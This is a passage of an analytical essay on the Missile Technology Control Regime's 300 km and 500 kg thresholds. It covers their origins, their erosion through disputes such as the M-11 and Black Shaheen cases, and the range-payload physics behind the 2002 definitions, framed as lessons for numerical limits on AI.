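# The range and payload thresholds of the Missile Technology Control Regime, their erosion, and what they suggest for numerical limits on AI

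## The regime and the reasons for 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement through which 35 states restrict exports of missiles and drones, and of the parts and know-how for making them. Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States announced it on 16 April 1987. They wanted to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon, and they used range and payload to identify those missiles. The strictest controls apply to any unmanned system able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Looser controls apply to a system that falls short of either figure.

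Both numbers still stand after nearly forty years, though missiles, drones and the interests of the member states have changed a great deal. The regime's history is therefore an unusually long record of what happens to a numerical limit on a technology. That record is newly useful because governments now write numerical limits for artificial intelligence, some of them defined by the amount of computing used to train a model. How far the comparison holds depends on details, starting with where the missile numbers came from and what they stood for.

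### How the regime works

A government that joins the MTCR (a "partner") promises to apply common rules through its own export law, and it alone decides on each licence. The MTCR is not a treaty and has no inspectors, court or penalties of its own. No partner can veto another's sale, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. France runs the point of contact in Paris. The partners meet in full at least once a year to trade intelligence and discuss policy, and they keep the records confidential (Ozga 1994, *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*).

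The regime's founders considered a tighter arrangement, a treaty, and rejected it. Richard Speier, who opened the Pentagon's non-proliferation policy office in 1982 and spent ten years designing, negotiating and running the regime, gives the reasons in *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*. Governments can agree to abolish chemical weapons outright, but few want to abolish missiles, since anti-tank and air-defence missiles often help the side under attack. The same parts go into both unwelcome and welcome missiles, so somebody has to judge sales case by case. A treaty would have required a standing body to do this, like COCOM, the committee through which Western states vetted exports to the Soviet bloc, and the founders had seen how much staff time COCOM took up.

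Speier adds a point about bargaining that bears on any numerical limit. States negotiating a treaty want assurance that whatever it does not forbid, it allows, so a line in a treaty becomes a permit for everything beneath it. Speier's example was a proposal to extend worldwide the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, in which Washington and Moscow gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. With that treaty's 500 km floor in force everywhere, sellers of missiles with ranges of 300 to 500 km could cite it as their excuse. (The same treaty may be why people sometimes misquote the MTCR's range limit as 500 km.)

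The regime's loose form caused problems within a year. In the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that firms in several West European partner states were supplying Argentina's Condor II, a rocket with a projected range of 800 to 1,000 km (Bowen 1997, *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*). When the partners later compared their national control lists, they found that they were not controlling the same items consistently. The US Congress responded in November 1990 with a law that requires the American government to punish companies and foreign entities for trade that breaks the rules. Even then, Congress left other members' decisions unchallenged, because the sanctions do not apply where a partner government has approved the export.

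Changing the regime's texts requires consensus, as does admitting a new member. Italy blocked India's application in October 2015, and India joined the following June. Russia has been a member since 1995, so changing either threshold would now require agreement from Washington, Moscow and the 33 other members. Members do agree on small technical revisions. Those in the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) change only the entry for maraging steel, a very strong alloy used for rocket motor casings.

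That Annex, a technical list of controlled items, is one of the regime's two texts. The other, the Guidelines, sets out the principles for deciding on exports. The Annex has two parts. Category I, the shorter one, covers complete rockets and drones that reach both thresholds, their major subsystems (rocket stages, engines, re-entry vehicles, guidance sets) and the facilities for producing them. Rockets here include satellite launchers and sounding rockets, which carry instruments into the upper atmosphere, and drones include cruise missiles. Category II is the rest of the list, which includes propellants, composites, gyroscopes, test stands and many other items with civilian uses.

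The Guidelines set a "strong presumption to deny" Category I exports. Partners approve them only in rare cases, and a partner that does so must itself take responsibility for how the buyer uses the item, whereas an ordinary sale might rest on the buyer's promise. The presumption applies whatever the purpose of the purchase, so partners treat a research rocket the same way as a ballistic missile with the same range. They do not export production facilities at all, because a country that receives a missile factory can become a supplier, and the founders did not want to create more suppliers. A system that contains a Category I component also counts as Category I, unless nobody could separate, remove or copy the component.

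Officials review exports of Category II items case by case, weighing whether the buyer wants weapons of mass destruction, what its missile and space programmes can do, and how much the item would add to them. Case-by-case review alone would tempt each government to approve sales that others had refused. So a partner that denies an export notifies the rest, and they deny similar exports unless they first consult that partner. In a chapter for the U.S. Institute of Peace, Speier writes that this "no-undercut" rule appealed to exporters because they could give up a sale without a competitor taking it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, adopted the same rule in the early 1990s.

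### Where the numbers came from

At the end of the 1970s, American officials began to worry seriously about the spread of missiles. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and India flew a satellite launcher in July 1980. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned in its 1980 annual report that a foreign buyer could acquire American missile technology piece by piece through ordinary commercial licences, ostensibly for civilian purposes.

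On 30 November 1982, President Ronald Reagan signed the directive that started the work. The White House's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982), usually called NSDD-70, contains no figures for range or weight. It covers any unmanned vehicle that someone could reasonably adapt for nuclear delivery over "a significant distance", meaning beyond the immediate battlefield. It already provides for exempting friends and allies case by case, and names the United Kingdom as a country that should have an exemption.

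An official at a licensing desk cannot do much with "a significant distance". The Pentagon supplied something firmer, and the account of how it did so comes from inside: Speier (1995), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, wrote a first-hand history of the negotiations. The key passage is reproduced in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that calls for much looser controls. On 3 June 1983 a Defense Department working group met and tentatively agreed on three criteria for a "nuclear-capable" missile: a payload of 500 kg, a range of 300 km, and a circular error probable of 10 km at full range. (Circular error probable, or CEP, is the radius of the circle around the target within which half the shots land.)

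The weight came from a staff member of Z Division, the nuclear non-proliferation group at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The staff member estimated that the lightest nuclear payload that proliferators of concern were likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg.

The group based the range threshold on Korea, the most compact theatre to which it expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. A planner there would want to keep launchers well back from the demilitarised zone between North and South and still hit targets well beyond it. This required a range of about 300 km, which Speier describes as the "minimum range likely to be interesting to local strategic planners".

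The group based the accuracy figure on the damage that a 20-kiloton bomb, roughly the size of the first atomic weapons, would do to a city. Against a spread-out urban area, such a bomb still does most of its damage if it misses by a few kilometres, but at a CEP of about 10 km the misses begin to reduce the damage significantly. The group was prepared to leave less accurate missiles out of the regime because they were a poor way to deliver a scarce bomb.

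Item 1 of the Annex, which covers complete rockets and drones, uses only range and payload and leaves out this third criterion, accuracy. The 10 km figure appears instead among the subsystems, where a guidance set belongs to Category I if it can hold a missile's error to 3.33 per cent of its range, which is 10 km at 300 km. Dropping accuracy from the main test extended it to missiles too inaccurate to hit a city. It also spared the partners some arguments, because accuracy is hard to judge from outside and an owner can improve it after the sale by fitting better guidance.

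The range and payload thresholds were part of a dispute between the US State and Defense Departments. State had drafted a policy under which officials would decide every export case by case, with several objectives in mind. Defense responded with what Speier calls a "short list of denials", which put a total embargo on missiles and space launchers above 500 kg and 300 km, along with their major components and factories. The other six governments accepted this list within months as the core of the future regime, and it became Category I. By 1985, an interim agreement defined a nuclear-capable missile by the two figures, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

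Agreeing on how to treat missiles above the line proved much harder. The State Department thought an embargo would be impossible to negotiate, while the Defense Department thought anything less would be worthless. The other governments waited, puzzled, for nearly a year in 1984 while the two departments argued. The compromise, reached only in 1986, was a flat ban on exporting production facilities and a strong presumption of denial for exports of everything else in Category I. The partners also spent a year and a half debating satellite launchers, which some of them wanted to restrict less. Those partners eventually gave way because changing the payload and guidance instructions is enough to turn a launcher into a long-range missile.

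Published accounts also give origins other than Korea for the 300 km figure. Bowen writes that the distances in question "referred primarily to the Middle East". A Canadian government release, which Ozga cites, ties the figure to most of the theatres where a nuclear missile might be used, and adds that it was a convenient, workable and achievable number to build controls around. Speier is the better source on what the Pentagon group was considering in 1983. Vann Van Diepen, who later led American work on the regime, notes in a foreword to the history that it reflects a dislike of the State Department, but that is no reason to doubt the part about Korea. The accounts may well be compatible, since a number that began with one map still had to suit six other governments, and there was a particular missile to stop in the Middle East.

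That missile was the Soviet Scud. According to CSIS, it was the only complete ballistic missile above the line that had spread widely by 1987. Bowen gives the range of the common version, the Scud-B, as 280 km, but it counts as above the line because its warhead weighs about a tonne and it can fly more than 300 km with a lighter one. The Soviet Union dominated the trade in complete missiles and was not a founder of the regime, so the seven founding governments were giving up few sales of complete missiles. They asked their own industries to give up some exports of components, know-how and space technology, and their disagreements were over space technology.

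### The argument behind the numbers

The thresholds assume that a new nuclear state's first bomb will weigh about 500 kg or more, and that a nuclear strike worth planning for needs a range of about 300 km. On these assumptions, a missile that falls short of either figure adds little to the nuclear danger, so partners can treat it more leniently.

The premise about warhead weight began as one staff member's estimate, which had a wide spread and covered only the "medium-term future" of 1983, now long past. The working group chose 500 kg, near the cautious end of the spread, though a 450 kg warhead would still have fallen below the threshold. Later statements of the rule left out both the spread and the time limit. Speier (1997), in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing*, told senators that 500 kg "is the weight of a relatively unsophisticated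 nuclear warhead", and the Arms Control Association gives it as the minimum for a first-generation one. These statements treat a forecast almost as a physical constant. The forecast also applied only to states new to building nuclear weapons. A state that keeps testing learns to build lighter bombs, and one that obtains a proven design may never need to build a heavy one.

The 300 km threshold reflects the range a planner would prefer, but missiles with less range can still be useful in Korea. Seoul is roughly 50 km from the demilitarised zone, so a North Korean missile with a range of 100 km could hit it from a launcher some way behind the front. A short-range missile has to be placed closer to the enemy, where it is easier to find and destroy, but that does not make it useless. South Korea also agreed in 1979 to keep the range of its own missiles under 180 km, which is hard to reconcile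 with the idea that nothing below 300 km matters in that theatre. However, the group based its figure on the most compact theatre it could think of. An attacker almost anywhere else would need more range, so 300 km errs towards caution as a threshold for the whole world.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs further support. A system must meet both thresholds to enter Category I, so a missile that cannot carry more than 450 kg over any useful distance stays out, however far it flies. Excluding it is sensible only if every warhead that matters weighs more than 500 kg. The conclusion also assumes that a missile's range and payload are fixed, but an owner can often increase the range by reducing the payload, as the partners note in the Annex.

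The regime also leaves out aircraft, which can carry a nuclear bomb. When American officials announced the regime in 1987, they defended the omission partly on the grounds that a missile attack is faster and more surprising. They also said, as Bowen reports, that there was no feasible way to impose comparable controls on an aircraft market that had existed for decades and was worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The founders therefore decided what the regime would cover partly by what they could control.

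The thresholds also rested on an assumption, reasonable in 1983 and mostly unstated, that missiles of this size with ordinary explosives were not worth stopping. Without precise guidance, a long-range missile needs a very large weapon to make up for its inaccuracy. CSIS notes that a ballistic missile programme was therefore, for many years, the best single indicator that a state meant to acquire nuclear weapons.

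Speier's defence of the numbers does not require the premises to be exactly right. A directive that preceded NSDD-70 in 1982 had nearly twenty objectives for keeping space cooperation peaceful, but in Speier's judgement it gave no useful guidance for preventing missile proliferation. Category I marked off a small class of objects "with engineering precision", which let the partners attach a severe rule to it. Purpose would have been a much weaker basis for the rule, because a buyer can disguise a missile programme as a space programme, and the MTCR itself describes the technology of the two as virtually identical. Officials can, however, estimate a rocket's range and payload regardless of who owns it or what the owner says it is for.

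This is the argument for using a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a danger nobody can measure directly. The argument is good as long as the proxy tracks the danger, and the payload figure was the first to stop doing so.

### Chemical and biological warheads

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for a variety of missiles. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector 2018) identifies this as the cause of the regime's largest revision. Such payloads can weigh much less than a crude nuclear weapon, and they have no natural minimum weight. A fission bomb needs a certain quantity of material and a good deal of machinery around it, whereas a smaller load of nerve agent still works but kills fewer people. No lower payload threshold would therefore have had the same justification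 as 500 kilograms.

Lowering the figures was nonetheless the obvious proposal, and members of the British parliament had already raised it. In June 1990 the minister William Waldegrave replied that there were "no plans to lower the MTCR range and warhead parameters" (Hansard, 1990). A year later, after the war, Douglas Hogg was slightly less firm. He said that the parameters existed to combat delivery systems for nuclear weapons, and that the government would need to look carefully at any proposal to change them (Hansard, 1991). Trade was another reason to keep the figures where they were. Partners regularly sold smaller missiles to countries outside the regime, as Ozga notes, and a threshold low enough to catch every possible chemical weapon would have covered much of that trade.

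So the partners kept both numbers and changed other parts of the regime. They widened its stated purpose from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological). They agreed on the changes in the summer of 1992, and the new Guidelines took effect in January 1993.

They also added Item 19 to the Annex. It covers complete rockets and drones with a range of 300 km or more, whatever their payload, so it drops the premise about weight but keeps the one about range. But Item 19 is in Category II, so governments review sales of long-range missiles with light payloads case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to Category I. Another entry in the item covers drones of any range that are equipped to spray aerosols, an obvious way to spread chemical or biological agents.

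A missile with a range of, say, 200 km and a chemical warhead still escaped the list, so the partners added a rule based on the buyer's intention. The strong presumption of denial now extends to any missile, listed or not, and to any item in the Annex, if the exporting government judges from "all available, persuasive information" that the buyer intends to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Speier's 1997 testimony contrasts this rule, which applies to intentions regardless of capability, with the range and payload rule, which applies to capability regardless of purpose.

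The United States had already faced the problem that the second rule addresses. Before the Gulf War, Bowen explains, the Commerce Department could not legally block an export over missile concerns unless the item was on the MTCR's list, and sales to Iraq showed that no list could include everything a missile builder might use. From December 1990, American exporters needed a licence for any shipment they knew might be going to a missile project of concern, however ordinary the goods. The United States then pressed its partners to adopt similar rules.

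An intention test covers cases that a numerical threshold misses, but it binds governments less firmly. The Arms Control Association calls the assessment more difficult and more subjective. Two governments that examine the same missile will probably agree on its range, but given the same intelligence about a customer, they can reach opposite views. The government with the contract has a reason to find the evidence unpersuasive, and no outside body can overrule it. Bowen writes that after 1993 the regime's focus became the intention of the recipient, which goes too far. The regime had added a second kind of rule for cases its numbers did not cover, but the Category I rule stayed as strict as before and required no finding about anyone's intentions.

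### Five routes of erosion

The partners have not moved the main threshold since. But a threshold can erode, or lose practical force, without being moved. The consensus rule makes erosion more likely, because a government that dislikes the threshold has little hope of changing it but several ways to get around it. Erosion has happened in five ways, which differ in who causes it and what could stop it.

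In disputed counting, all sides accept the limit but disagree about whether a particular missile exceeds it. In the 1980s, China developed the M-11 missile for export, with a range that Bowen gives as 280 km. The American government held that with a smaller warhead the M-11 would fly more than 300 km and still carry more than 500 kg, but the Chinese leadership denied that it exceeded the limits. Clearer definitions of range and payload can narrow such a dispute if both sides adopt them.

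A manufacturer who knows the threshold can design a weapon with a range of 290 km, or a payload of 480 kg, and sell something almost as capable as what the partners meant to restrict, without anyone disputing its specifications. Better measurement would not prevent this, because the measurements are already correct. Lowering the threshold would not prevent it either, because manufacturers could design weapons just below the new one.

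An exception is made when a system is known to be above the threshold but a government permits it because of who owns it or who wants it. American policy requires new members that are not recognised nuclear powers to give up missiles above the threshold, yet in 1998 the United States let Ukraine join and keep its Scuds. The "rare occasions" wording in the Guidelines leaves room for such decisions, as the British exemption in NSDD-70 did before the regime existed. Governments limit these exceptions mostly because they fear that other partners will claim their own.

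A government can also redefine what the rule covers. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would no longer apply the strict Category I treatment to drones that fly slower than 800 km an hour, and in September 2025 it began reviewing certain drones much as it reviews fighter aircraft. Neither the drones nor the 300 km and 500 kg thresholds had changed. Christopher Ford, then the official presenting the policy, argued in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR* that the 1980s benchmark "has not held up well" for unmanned aircraft, many of which meet the definition without posing the nuclear threat that motivated it. This is a serious argument that the old weight premise also fails in the opposite direction, by covering too much. But it came from the government of a country that makes such drones and wanted to sell them.

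The last route is technological change that makes missiles more dangerous in ways other than range or payload, which can happen even while every partner obeys the rules. Accuracy is the clearest example. CSIS argues that as precise guidance spread, strategically important attacks with non-nuclear warheads became a central worry. A missile does not need a 500 kg payload for such an attack. Keeping the June 1983 accuracy criterion would not have caught this change, because it separated missiles that could hit a city, with a margin of 10 km, from those that could not, while a modern guided missile can hit a chosen building.

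## How range and payload are measured and traded against each other

A missile flies further with a light warhead than with a heavy one, so its performance is a curve on a graph showing the range for each payload. The Category I threshold is one point on that graph, a 500 kg payload carried 300 km. A missile belongs in Category I if its curve passes through or above that point, even if the maker advertises some other combination of range and payload. Governments have disagreed about how to draw the curve, and about whether they need to look beyond the advertised combination at all.

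### Why a lighter missile flies further

A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in the flight and coasts the rest of the way, like a thrown stone. How far it goes depends mostly on its speed when the engine stops. For an ideal missile, one that loses nothing to gravity or air resistance, the rocket equation gives that speed:

burnout speed = exhaust speed × ln (mass at launch ÷ mass at burnout)

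Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the exhaust speed is the speed at which hot gas leaves the nozzle. *The Missile Programs of North Korea, Iraq, and Iran* (Siegel 2001) gives a typical exhaust speed of around 2,500 metres per second. At launch the missile consists of fuel, structure and payload, and at burnout only the structure and payload are left. Removing 100 kg of payload reduces both the launch mass and the burnout mass by 100 kg, but this is a much larger share of the burnout mass. The ratio of launch mass to burnout mass therefore rises, and the missile reaches a higher speed.

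The next step turns speed into distance. Suppose that the Earth is flat and airless and that the missile starts at 45 degrees, the best angle. If its speed is v, it moves upwards and forwards at v/√2 each. Gravity (g, or 9.81 metres per second squared) brings it back to the ground after √2 × v/g seconds, and in that time it has covered a distance of

range = v² ÷ g

Range therefore grows with the square of the burnout speed, so a missile that is 10 per cent faster flies 21 per cent further. The flat-earth formula works well at the distances that matter here. Siegel's table of required speeds lists 1,700 metres per second for a range of 300 km, and the formula gives 295 km at that speed. It underestimates the range of intercontinental missiles because the ground curves away beneath them. At 7,200 metres per second, the formula gives about 5,300 km, while Siegel's table gives 10,000 km.

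### The Scud-B as a worked example

Wright and Kadyshev (1994), in *An Analysis of the North Korean Nodong Missile*, published enough data on the Soviet Scud-B to try this on a real missile. The Scud-B weighs 6,370 kg at launch, of which 985 kg is payload, 4,000 kg is propellant and 1,385 kg is the empty missile. They assume a specific impulse (the usual measure of a rocket engine's efficiency) of 230 seconds, which, multiplied by g, gives an exhaust speed of about 2,256 metres per second. They calculate a maximum range of 290 to 300 km.

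With the full payload, the missile weighs 2,370 kg at burnout. The ratio of launch mass to burnout mass is 2.69, the natural logarithm of that is 0.989, and the ideal burnout speed is about 2,230 metres per second. A 300 km flight needs only about 1,715 metres per second by the range formula. The missile loses the other 515 or so to gravity and air resistance during the roughly 70 seconds that the engine runs.

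Now cut the payload to 500 kg and leave everything else alone. The two masses fall to 5,885 kg and 1,885 kg, the ratio rises to 3.12, and the ideal speed rises to about 2,570 metres per second. If gravity and air still take 515, the missile reaches about 2,055 metres per second and flies 430 km. If the losses grow in proportion to the speed instead, it is 15 per cent faster than before and flies a third further, or about 400 km. The same calculation for other payloads gives a rough version of the Scud-B's whole curve:

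| Payload (kg) | Ratio of masses | Ideal burnout speed (m/s) | Range if losses grow with speed (km) | Range if losses stay fixed (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 2.55 | 2,110 | 270 | 260 |
| 985 | 2.69 | 2,230 | 300 | 300 |
| 750 | 2.87 | 2,380 | 340 | 355 |
| 500 | 3.12 | 2,570 | 400 | 430 |
| 250 | 3.45 | 2,790 | 470 | 530 |

Assuming fixed losses seems to give more accurate results. Wright and Kadyshev find from their curves that the Scud-B would have to shed more than 150 kg to gain 40 km of range, and the calculation with fixed losses gives about 175 kg. They also find that raising the specific impulse from 230 to 240 seconds adds roughly 40 km at full payload, compared with 35 km in the calculation.

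This leaves out several effects. Air resistance slows a light missile more than a heavy one of the same shape. The height and distance downrange at which the engine stops also change slightly with the payload. A lighter payload in the nose shifts the missile's balance towards the tail, which can make it unstable without added ballast, and the guidance system needs new settings. The missile also comes down faster, which puts more stress on it.

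Iraq made the al-Hussein, which had a range of about 600 km, by lengthening the Scud's fuel tanks and reducing its payload. Wright and Kadyshev note that the missile's body almost always broke up on the way down, and a warhead that comes loose this way is less accurate. So a country can trade payload for range, but it loses some reliability and accuracy, which may not matter much to a buyer who wants to hit a city.

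### The M-11

The same trade-off was central to a dispute between the United States and China that lasted most of the 1990s. The M-11 is a mobile, solid-fuel missile that China revealed in 1988 and sold, in whole or in part, to Pakistan. A manufacturer's brochure reportedly gave it an 800 kg warhead and a range of just under 300 km, according to the Risk Report's *China’s Missile Sales to Islamabad Worry Washington*. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal, 1994) puts the range with that warhead at 280 km.

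China judged the M-11 by its range with an 800 kg warhead, and the United States by its range with 500 kg. The physics strongly supports the American position. A Scud-B would gain 20 km of range if its payload were reduced by about 90 kg, and the M-11's payload could be reduced by 300 kg. The M-11 has different motors, so the Scud-B figures do not apply exactly, but it is hard to see how it could fail to gain the 20 km it needed to reach the threshold.

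China's case was partly legal. It had promised in early 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines and parameters, which were then still the original 1987 version. The Risk Report says the members clarified only in 1993 that governments should take the trade-off between range and payload into account. Chinese officials could therefore argue that they had accepted a rule about a missile's range and payload as sold, without adjusting for that trade-off.

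Chen (1994), in *The Need for a Greater Chinese Role in Missile Nonproliferation Issues*, writes that China saw the M-11 as a tactical weapon, while the West classed it as strategic. The seven founders had not consulted China when they chose their parameters. In Chen's view, they could have settled such questions of definition in the 1980s if China had taken part. Chen also cites an estimate from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London that the M-11's range was only 120 to 150 km, which would have put it well below the range threshold.

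Wolfsthal doubts that including China in the drafting would have helped. Other states that were not included have complied with the regime, and China made its promise knowing that the United States took it to cover the M-11. James Baker, the American secretary of state, had said so publicly after talks in Beijing in November 1991. Wolfsthal thinks the real disagreement between the two governments was about how dangerous missiles were. China had lived within range of other countries' missiles for years and worried more about advanced combat aircraft. The regime does not cover these aircraft, and the United States was selling them to Taiwan.

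Whether the M-11 was in Category I mattered even if China had sent only parts. American law punishes trade in any item on the regime's list that contributes to a Category I missile in a country outside the regime. Chinese firms could therefore ship M-11 components without facing these penalties only if the missile fell below the Category I threshold. If it was above the threshold, delivering complete missiles would bring harsher penalties than shipping parts.

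The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1996 report for the US Congress, describes what followed. In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over M-11 technology, then lifted them the next March in return for China's promise. In December 1992 newspapers reported that American analysts had seen perhaps two dozen M-11s in Pakistan. Some officials replied that China might have stayed within the guidelines if it had modified the missiles first. In August 1993 the Clinton administration decided that China had shipped M-11 equipment, though not complete missiles, and imposed new sanctions on 11 Chinese entities. American satellite makers, which stood to lose business, lobbied against the sanctions.

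On 4 October 1994, the two sides agreed that the United States would lift the sanctions and China would stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The joint statement did not define "inherently capable", but a State Department fact sheet issued the same day, *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), said the ban would cover any missile that could generate enough energy to deliver 500 kg to 300 km, "regardless of its demonstrated or advertized combination of range and payload". Under this test, which applies to a missile's whole range-payload curve, the ban plainly covered the M-11.

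The two ministers who signed the deal described it differently at the ceremony (Christopher and Qian, 1994, *The U.S. and China*). Warren Christopher, the American secretary of state, said that China now accepted control of any missile with the inherent capability "to be modified to meet the MTCR thresholds". That goes further than the fact sheet, since an owner can modify a missile in many ways besides reducing its payload. Qian Qichen, the Chinese foreign minister, said that China was reaffirming its commitment of March 1992. He mentioned neither inherent capability nor the M-11. Wolfsthal writes that no Chinese official ever conceded that the M-11 fell under the guidelines, while the Congressional Research Service treats the statement as making this the official policy of both governments.

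The United States won the argument over how to count, at least on paper, but it is much less clear that this changed what China shipped. The 1994 promise covered complete missiles and did not mention technology, the subject of both rounds of sanctions. By 1995 most of the American intelligence community reportedly believed that more than 30 M-11s were stored in crates at Pakistan's Sargodha air base. China and Pakistan denied any transfer of M-11s, and nobody had a photograph of one outside its crate. Reports in 1996 said China was also helping Pakistan build a missile factory.

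China went further in November 2000, promising not to help other states develop missiles that could carry 500 kg for 300 km. In exchange, the United States agreed not to pursue sanctions against China over past transfers to Pakistan and Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*.

### Why altitude matters for a cruise missile

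A cruise missile flies like a small aircraft, with its engine running all the way, so its range depends on different things. The standard formula is the Breguet range equation, which for a jet is

range = (V ÷ c) × (L ÷ D) × ln (mass at start ÷ mass at end)

V is the speed through the air, c is fuel consumption (the weight of fuel the engine burns each hour for each unit of thrust), and L ÷ D is the lift of the wings and body divided by the drag. The equation assumes steady cruising, so it leaves out the climb and any manoeuvres.

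Altitude affects a cruise missile's range mainly through drag, which has two parts. The first is the resistance of the air the missile pushes through, which falls in proportion as the air gets thinner. The second, called induced drag, comes from producing lift. It rises in thin air because the wings have to meet the air at a steeper angle to produce enough lift to support the missile's weight in level flight. A missile flying fast near the ground meets mostly the first kind of drag, so it can fly farther by going higher.

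Suppose, for illustration, that pushing through the air accounts for 90 per cent of the drag at sea level and induced drag for the other 10. At an altitude of 10 km the air is about a third as dense. At the same speed, the 90 falls to about 30 and the 10 rises to about 30, so the total drops from 100 to about 60. The missile then needs about 40 per cent less thrust, and the same fuel takes it about two-thirds further. Colder air usually helps the engine a little too. Above some height, induced drag rises faster than the other drag falls, so climbing further increases the total.

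The missile may still have to fly low in a real attack, because low flight hides it from radar. Its sea-level range is therefore useful to an air force planning a raid, even though it is much shorter than the maximum distance the missile can fly.

Trading payload for range also works differently in a cruise missile. Suppose one weighs 1,300 kg at launch, including 200 kg of fuel. By the Breguet equation, removing 100 kg of payload increases its range by only about 9 per cent, but replacing that payload with fuel increases it by 57 per cent. A small change inside the missile can therefore matter more than a large cut in its warhead, and an outsider will have trouble seeing that change.

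### The Black Shaheen

In 1998 France announced that it would sell the United Arab Emirates (UAE) a stealthy, air-launched cruise missile called the Black Shaheen. It was an export version of a missile that France and Britain had developed together, which the French call SCALP and the British call Storm Shadow. CSIS's *SCALP EG / Storm Shadow / SCALP Naval / Black Shaheen / APACHE AP* gives the export version a range of 290 km and a payload of under 500 kg. Its makers reportedly changed both to comply with the regime.

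The United States objected that the missile was in Category I. Arms Control Wonk's *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011), by the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, explains that the two sides reached different numbers because France and Britain had calculated the range at sea level, while the missile actually flies a more efficient path at high altitude. The US Air Force's intelligence centre for air and space weapons lists its range as more than 250 miles, or about 400 km. That is about 1.4 times 290 km, and under the Breguet equation altitude alone can easily account for a difference of that size.

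The sea-level figure had some justification. The regime did not define range at the time, so exporters had no rule on which altitude to use. CSIS notes that the Apache, the French missile from which the Black Shaheen derives, cruises at only 150 metres. Lewis also mentions reports that the manufacturer had reduced the fuel load, which would mean that the export version really had a shorter range than the original. But the Category I rule is about what a missile can do, and a range calculated only for low-level flight reflects how the seller expects the buyer to use it.

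Other partners were uneasy before the sale went through. Barrie, reporting for Flight International on the French offer, cited sources close to several member governments who thought it might break the Category I guidelines, "at least in spirit", because the missile's modular design would let it exceed the limits. The same report says that Britain's defence ministry rejected the first design that GEC-Marconi, a British company, entered for the same contract, because its range would be too easy to increase. The ministry approved a revised design. So at least one government was already considering how easily a missile's range could be increased, and not just its stated range, when it judged an export, even one by a domestic firm.

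France and Britain went ahead with the sale. According to CSIS, the UAE ordered 600 of the missiles, and deliveries seem to have taken place in 2003. The American government could not stop the sale, so it set out to change the rule.

### The definitions of 2002

In Warsaw in September 2002, the partners agreed to define "range" and "payload" for the first time, fifteen years after they began using the terms to sort missiles. The Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes* quotes Speier as saying that the new wording "closed some very important loopholes". According to Speier, some members had calculated a missile's range at altitudes that did not suit it to argue that they could export it.

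The MTCR Annex now defines range as the maximum distance a system can travel in stable flight, measured along the Earth's surface, so the extra length of a ballistic missile's arc through space is not counted. Four technical notes address particular ways of making the range figure smaller.

Under the first, governments are to assume a full load of fuel and use the maximum range the design allows. An exporter therefore cannot lower a missile's range figure by delivering it with half-empty tanks, which the buyer could fill. Fitting smaller tanks does lower the figure, because it changes the design. The reports about the Black Shaheen's reduced fuel load do not specify whether the manufacturer fitted smaller tanks or only partly filled them.

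Under the second note, governments must ignore external factors, such as operational restrictions and the reach of a radio link, when measuring range. A drone that can fly 600 km has a range of 600 km even if its operator loses contact after 200 km, because the owner could buy a better radio or program the route in advance. Governments must also ignore a promise to fly only short missions. The note is less clear about a limit written into the missile's software by its maker, which is hardly external but may be easy to remove.

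For rockets, the third note requires the trajectory that maximizes range. The calculation must assume the International Civil Aviation Organization's standard atmosphere and no wind. A seller therefore cannot understate the range by assuming an unusually steep path or a headwind.

The last note closed the loophole used for the Black Shaheen. When governments calculate the range of a drone, a category that includes cruise missiles, they must assume "the most fuel-efficient flight profile", meaning the best cruising speed and altitude, again in the standard atmosphere with no wind. They must also measure the distance one way, because a drone used as a weapon does not need to return. A reconnaissance drone that can fly out 200 km and back therefore has a range of at least 400 km.

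The regime defines payload as all the mass that a system can carry or deliver and does not use to maintain flight, and it lists what this includes for different types of vehicle. A cruise missile's payload is its warhead, fuzes and arming devices, plus any decoys, jammers, stealth equipment and supporting structures that can be removed without weakening the airframe. For other drones, it also includes cameras, recording equipment and parachutes. For a space launcher, it is the satellites and the hardware that joins them to the rocket. The payload of the SCALP cruise missile may therefore exceed the 400 kg that CSIS gives for its warhead.

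What counts as a ballistic missile's payload depends on whether the warhead separates in flight. If it does, the whole re-entry vehicle counts, including its guidance equipment. If the warhead stays attached, as on the Scud-B, governments count the explosives, the fuzes, and any supports and countermeasures that could be removed safely. A designer can therefore reduce the counted payload by making the supports part of the load-bearing structure, without changing the missile's effect on its target.

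The broad definition of payload includes more than the nuclear device, which makes the 500 kg threshold somewhat stricter than a comparison with the weight of a bomb would suggest. Siegel estimates that a long-range North Korean missile with a payload of 1,000 kg would have about 750 kg for the re-entry vehicle, including perhaps 500 kg for the device itself. In the same proportions, a missile at the 500 kg threshold would carry a device of only 250 kg, well below the 1983 estimate of 450 to 1,000 kg for a bomb. The difference would be smaller for a short-range missile, which needs less protection from heat.

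### The instruction to consider the trade-off

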